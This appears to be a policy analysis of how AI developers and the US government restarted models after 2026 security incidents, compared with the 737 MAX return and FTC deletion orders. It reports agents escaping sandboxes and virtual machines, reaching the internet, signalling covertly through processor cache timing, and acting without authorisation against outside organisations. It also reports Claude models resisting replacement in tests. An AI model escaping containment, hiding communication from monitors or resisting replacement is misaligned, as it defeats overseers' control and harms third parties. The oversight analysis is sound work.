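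For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than the old safeguards did.

A 99 percent block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says the model may still respond in the remaining cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the government can't have required that.

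The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post includes neither CAISI's test results nor the standard the model had to meet. CAISI was a real check on Anthropic, but not an independent check on the government, because it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. If the researchers' praise also covered the old safeguards, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the original order is harder to justify.

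Lifting the controls ended the bar on foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also made commitments that would outlast the pause. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government tests and set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. These are company promises, and the post mentions no penalty for breaking them.

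### OpenAI's restarts in July and August

After agents crashed OpenAI's package server in early July, engineers removed a shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes into the server and limited the requests agents could make. The first restart of cybersecurity tests, on July 7, failed the next day when agents reached the internet by another route, according to the OpenAI technical report.

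The engineers had repaired the flaw they knew about, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet understood the wider problem. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the leaders handling the July response missed the significance. Whoever approves a restart should therefore ask whether the known flaw is gone and what else staff have noticed about the model.

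After OpenAI discovered the intrusion, it first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided whether each kind of research job could safely resume. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to better-isolated environments, and safety and alignment research had priority.

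OpenAI treated training separately. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

Restarting one workload at a time makes sense because the same model can be much more dangerous in some jobs than in others. A job without tools can't break into a server, so it doesn't need to wait for better network isolation. This approach requires an accurate list of jobs and ongoing computing power for monitoring. OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered any use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent of the computing power of the monitored work.

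OpenAI made these decisions itself and published only general criteria, so outsiders can't check why a particular job resumed. The decisions concerned models and jobs other than the research model it sealed in July, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced what will happen to that model.

### The September pause

On September 20, a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the monitors raised an alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

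OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The company had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some agents communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long the data took to load.

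OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. Models in training now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company concluded that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing.

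This is a modest claim, since it allows for a hidden route that is hard to use or an easy one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI couldn't have honestly claimed much more, because no test can rule out every route. But outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

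OpenAI was also still reviewing what its agents had done earlier. By October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Restarting before the review was finished was reasonable, because the new isolation doesn't depend on knowing every past incident. But the review could still uncover an escape method that the tests missed.

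The ban on internet access has no end date. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company did not describe the improvements.

### Approval for each new run

During the September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

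By November, OpenAI had built a central system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The system gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If someone stops a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, requests to frontier research models stay blocked until it recovers.

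This control deals directly with the September failure because it is in the shared infrastructure and doesn't rely on each job to shut itself down, as OpenAI explained on November 18. It could also enforce a decision about custody, since a job without approval wouldn't run. But OpenAI still approves its own justifications. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes safety reviews before a model advances to the next stage, with oversight from an internal advisory group and a committee of the board. The board committee is more independent than the advisory group but is still part of the company.

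Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, according to TechCrunch's coverage of a November essay from OpenAI. So the end of the delay wouldn't have released a suspect model from custody. The delay also reportedly had a set length, whereas OpenAI's pause ended after repairs and tests. A fixed length is easy to understand, but after an incident it could run out before anyone has solved the problem.

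The two companies did adopt a similar restriction. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban.

OpenAI now wants shared rules, partly because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it often doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards. According to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass set capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

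Perplexity might help show when a review is due, but it is a poor test of whether a repair has worked, because training a model not to break into servers may barely change how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The essay does not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

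### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots of an emergency procedure. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash happened three months later. Like OpenAI in early July, the FAA had relied on a partial remedy while the underlying problem remained.

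The aircraft's return took 20 months and had five main parts:

1. **Changes.** Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could push the nose down. The FAA also required changes to wiring, flight manuals and pilot training.
2. **Tests.** FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft, and pilots from several countries tried out the new training.
3. **Comment.** In August 2020 the FAA published a proposed directive with a summary of its review, and gave the public 45 days to comment.
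4. **Order.** On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the grounding and issued a final directive that answered the comments and listed the required changes.
5. **Checks on each aircraft.** Airlines had to install the changes, test the sensors and make a test flight before carrying passengers. The FAA inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating this to Boeing.

Even this procedure wasn't fully open, because the FAA withheld much of Boeing's technical material as confidential. Commenters could read the FAA's reasoning but couldn't repeat all the analysis behind it. A federal appeals court upheld the decision to withhold the material in 2023. Regulators outside the US made their own decisions, and the EU's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021 with some extra conditions.

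| | Fable 5 | OpenAI's frontier training | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allowed the restart | US government | OpenAI | FAA, then foreign regulators |
| Length of the stop | 18 days | 11 days | 20 months in the United States |
| Main evidence | Tests of a new classifier by Anthropic and CAISI | Agents' attempts to escape | Safety analysis, test flights and pilot trials |
| Public comment | None reported | None reported | 45 days |
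| Continuing conditions | Anthropic's promises to the government | No live internet during training, plus monitoring | Mandatory changes and pilot training |

### What suits a model that changes within weeks

A published order with reasons would work well for AI models. It needn't take long, and it would show outsiders which problem the developer had to fix and what evidence persuaded the authority. The Commerce Department could have published such an order for Fable 5 without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

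Public comment on each restart is less practical. The FAA's 45-day comment period was more than twice as long as the Fable 5 pause, and a developer could replace the model before such a period ended. People could instead comment in advance on the general standard that restarts must meet. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks and OpenAI's proposed thresholds are possible starting points, but both come from companies that would have to follow the standard.

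AI tests can be much faster than test flights because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testers also need many runs to catch rare failures. If an agent breaks out in one run in 1,000, 100 test runs will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. It takes roughly 3,000 runs without a breakout to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Retraining can also change other behaviour unintentionally, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as check the repair.

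The FAA checked each aircraft because maintenance and installation can differ. Identical copies of a model don't need separate behaviour tests, since matching hashes show that the weights are the same. But the same weights can run behind different filters on different cloud services, so the equivalent check would be to confirm that every service is using the new safeguards.

Approval of a specific version is the hardest part to adapt. The FAA's directive required particular software, so airlines couldn't quietly substitute other software. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from getting one model approved and then running another. But it could also stop the developer from quickly blocking a new jailbreak, because changing the filters would change the approved version. The restarts of 2026 don't show which changes should count as urgent repairs and which should need fresh approval.

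### Orders to delete a model

For several years, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

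The FTC has since obtained similar orders against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition. The aim is to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have collected or used. A company can stay in business after deletion. Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision, said its latest facial recognition model did not use Ever customers' data.

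These orders show that an American agency can get a company to agree to destroy a model. They are a weaker precedent for an AI incident, because the FTC objected to how companies had obtained or used the data. A model that breaks into another company may have been trained on lawful data. Sealing a copy of the model already keeps it out of use, so the main extra benefit of deleting it is that nobody can later steal or reopen it. Even after deletion, a sworn statement can't prove that no other copy exists.

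Once a model is destroyed, nobody can examine it again. If a model derived from it misbehaves a year later, investigators may want to test whether the original did the same.

### Promises to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. A retired model may therefore still be in storage after customers lose access to it.

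Anthropic gave four reasons for changing how it retires models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that a less final retirement would give models less reason to resist. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic considers this uncertain.

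Research is the strongest reason for keeping a model after an incident, because it does not depend on views about AI welfare. The argument about resistance is more speculative, since the resistance appeared in artificial tests and a promise of storage may not change it. None of the four reasons requires the model to stay in service, so Anthropic could keep its promise and still keep a dangerous model sealed.

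A company's promise to preserve a model's weights can't override an order to delete them. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 repeats Anthropic's promise but allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A deletion order is harder to reconcile with a legal duty to preserve evidence, because both are binding.

Suppose the FTC orders a company to delete a facial recognition model within 90 days, but a man jailed overnight after the model misidentified him is suing the company. His lawyers need the model to test how often it makes such mistakes. Such FTC orders usually let a company keep material that another law or court order requires it to keep. The company could then seal one copy, delete the others and destroy the sealed copy when the lawsuit ended. This would stop the company from profiting from the model in the meantime, but people whose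 photos helped train it would have to wait for full deletion.

If an order has no such exception, the company should ask the courts or agencies involved to resolve the conflict before the deadline. Keeping the model too long may violate the order, but the company can correct that later.

OpenAI may face this problem with its sealed research model. Fifteen state attorneys general have told the company to preserve its records of the July breach, and California is suing it. Deleting the model's weights now would be a serious legal risk, whether or not they count as records. Once those cases end, no AI law will govern whether OpenAI destroys the model, keeps it sealed or lets researchers use it again.
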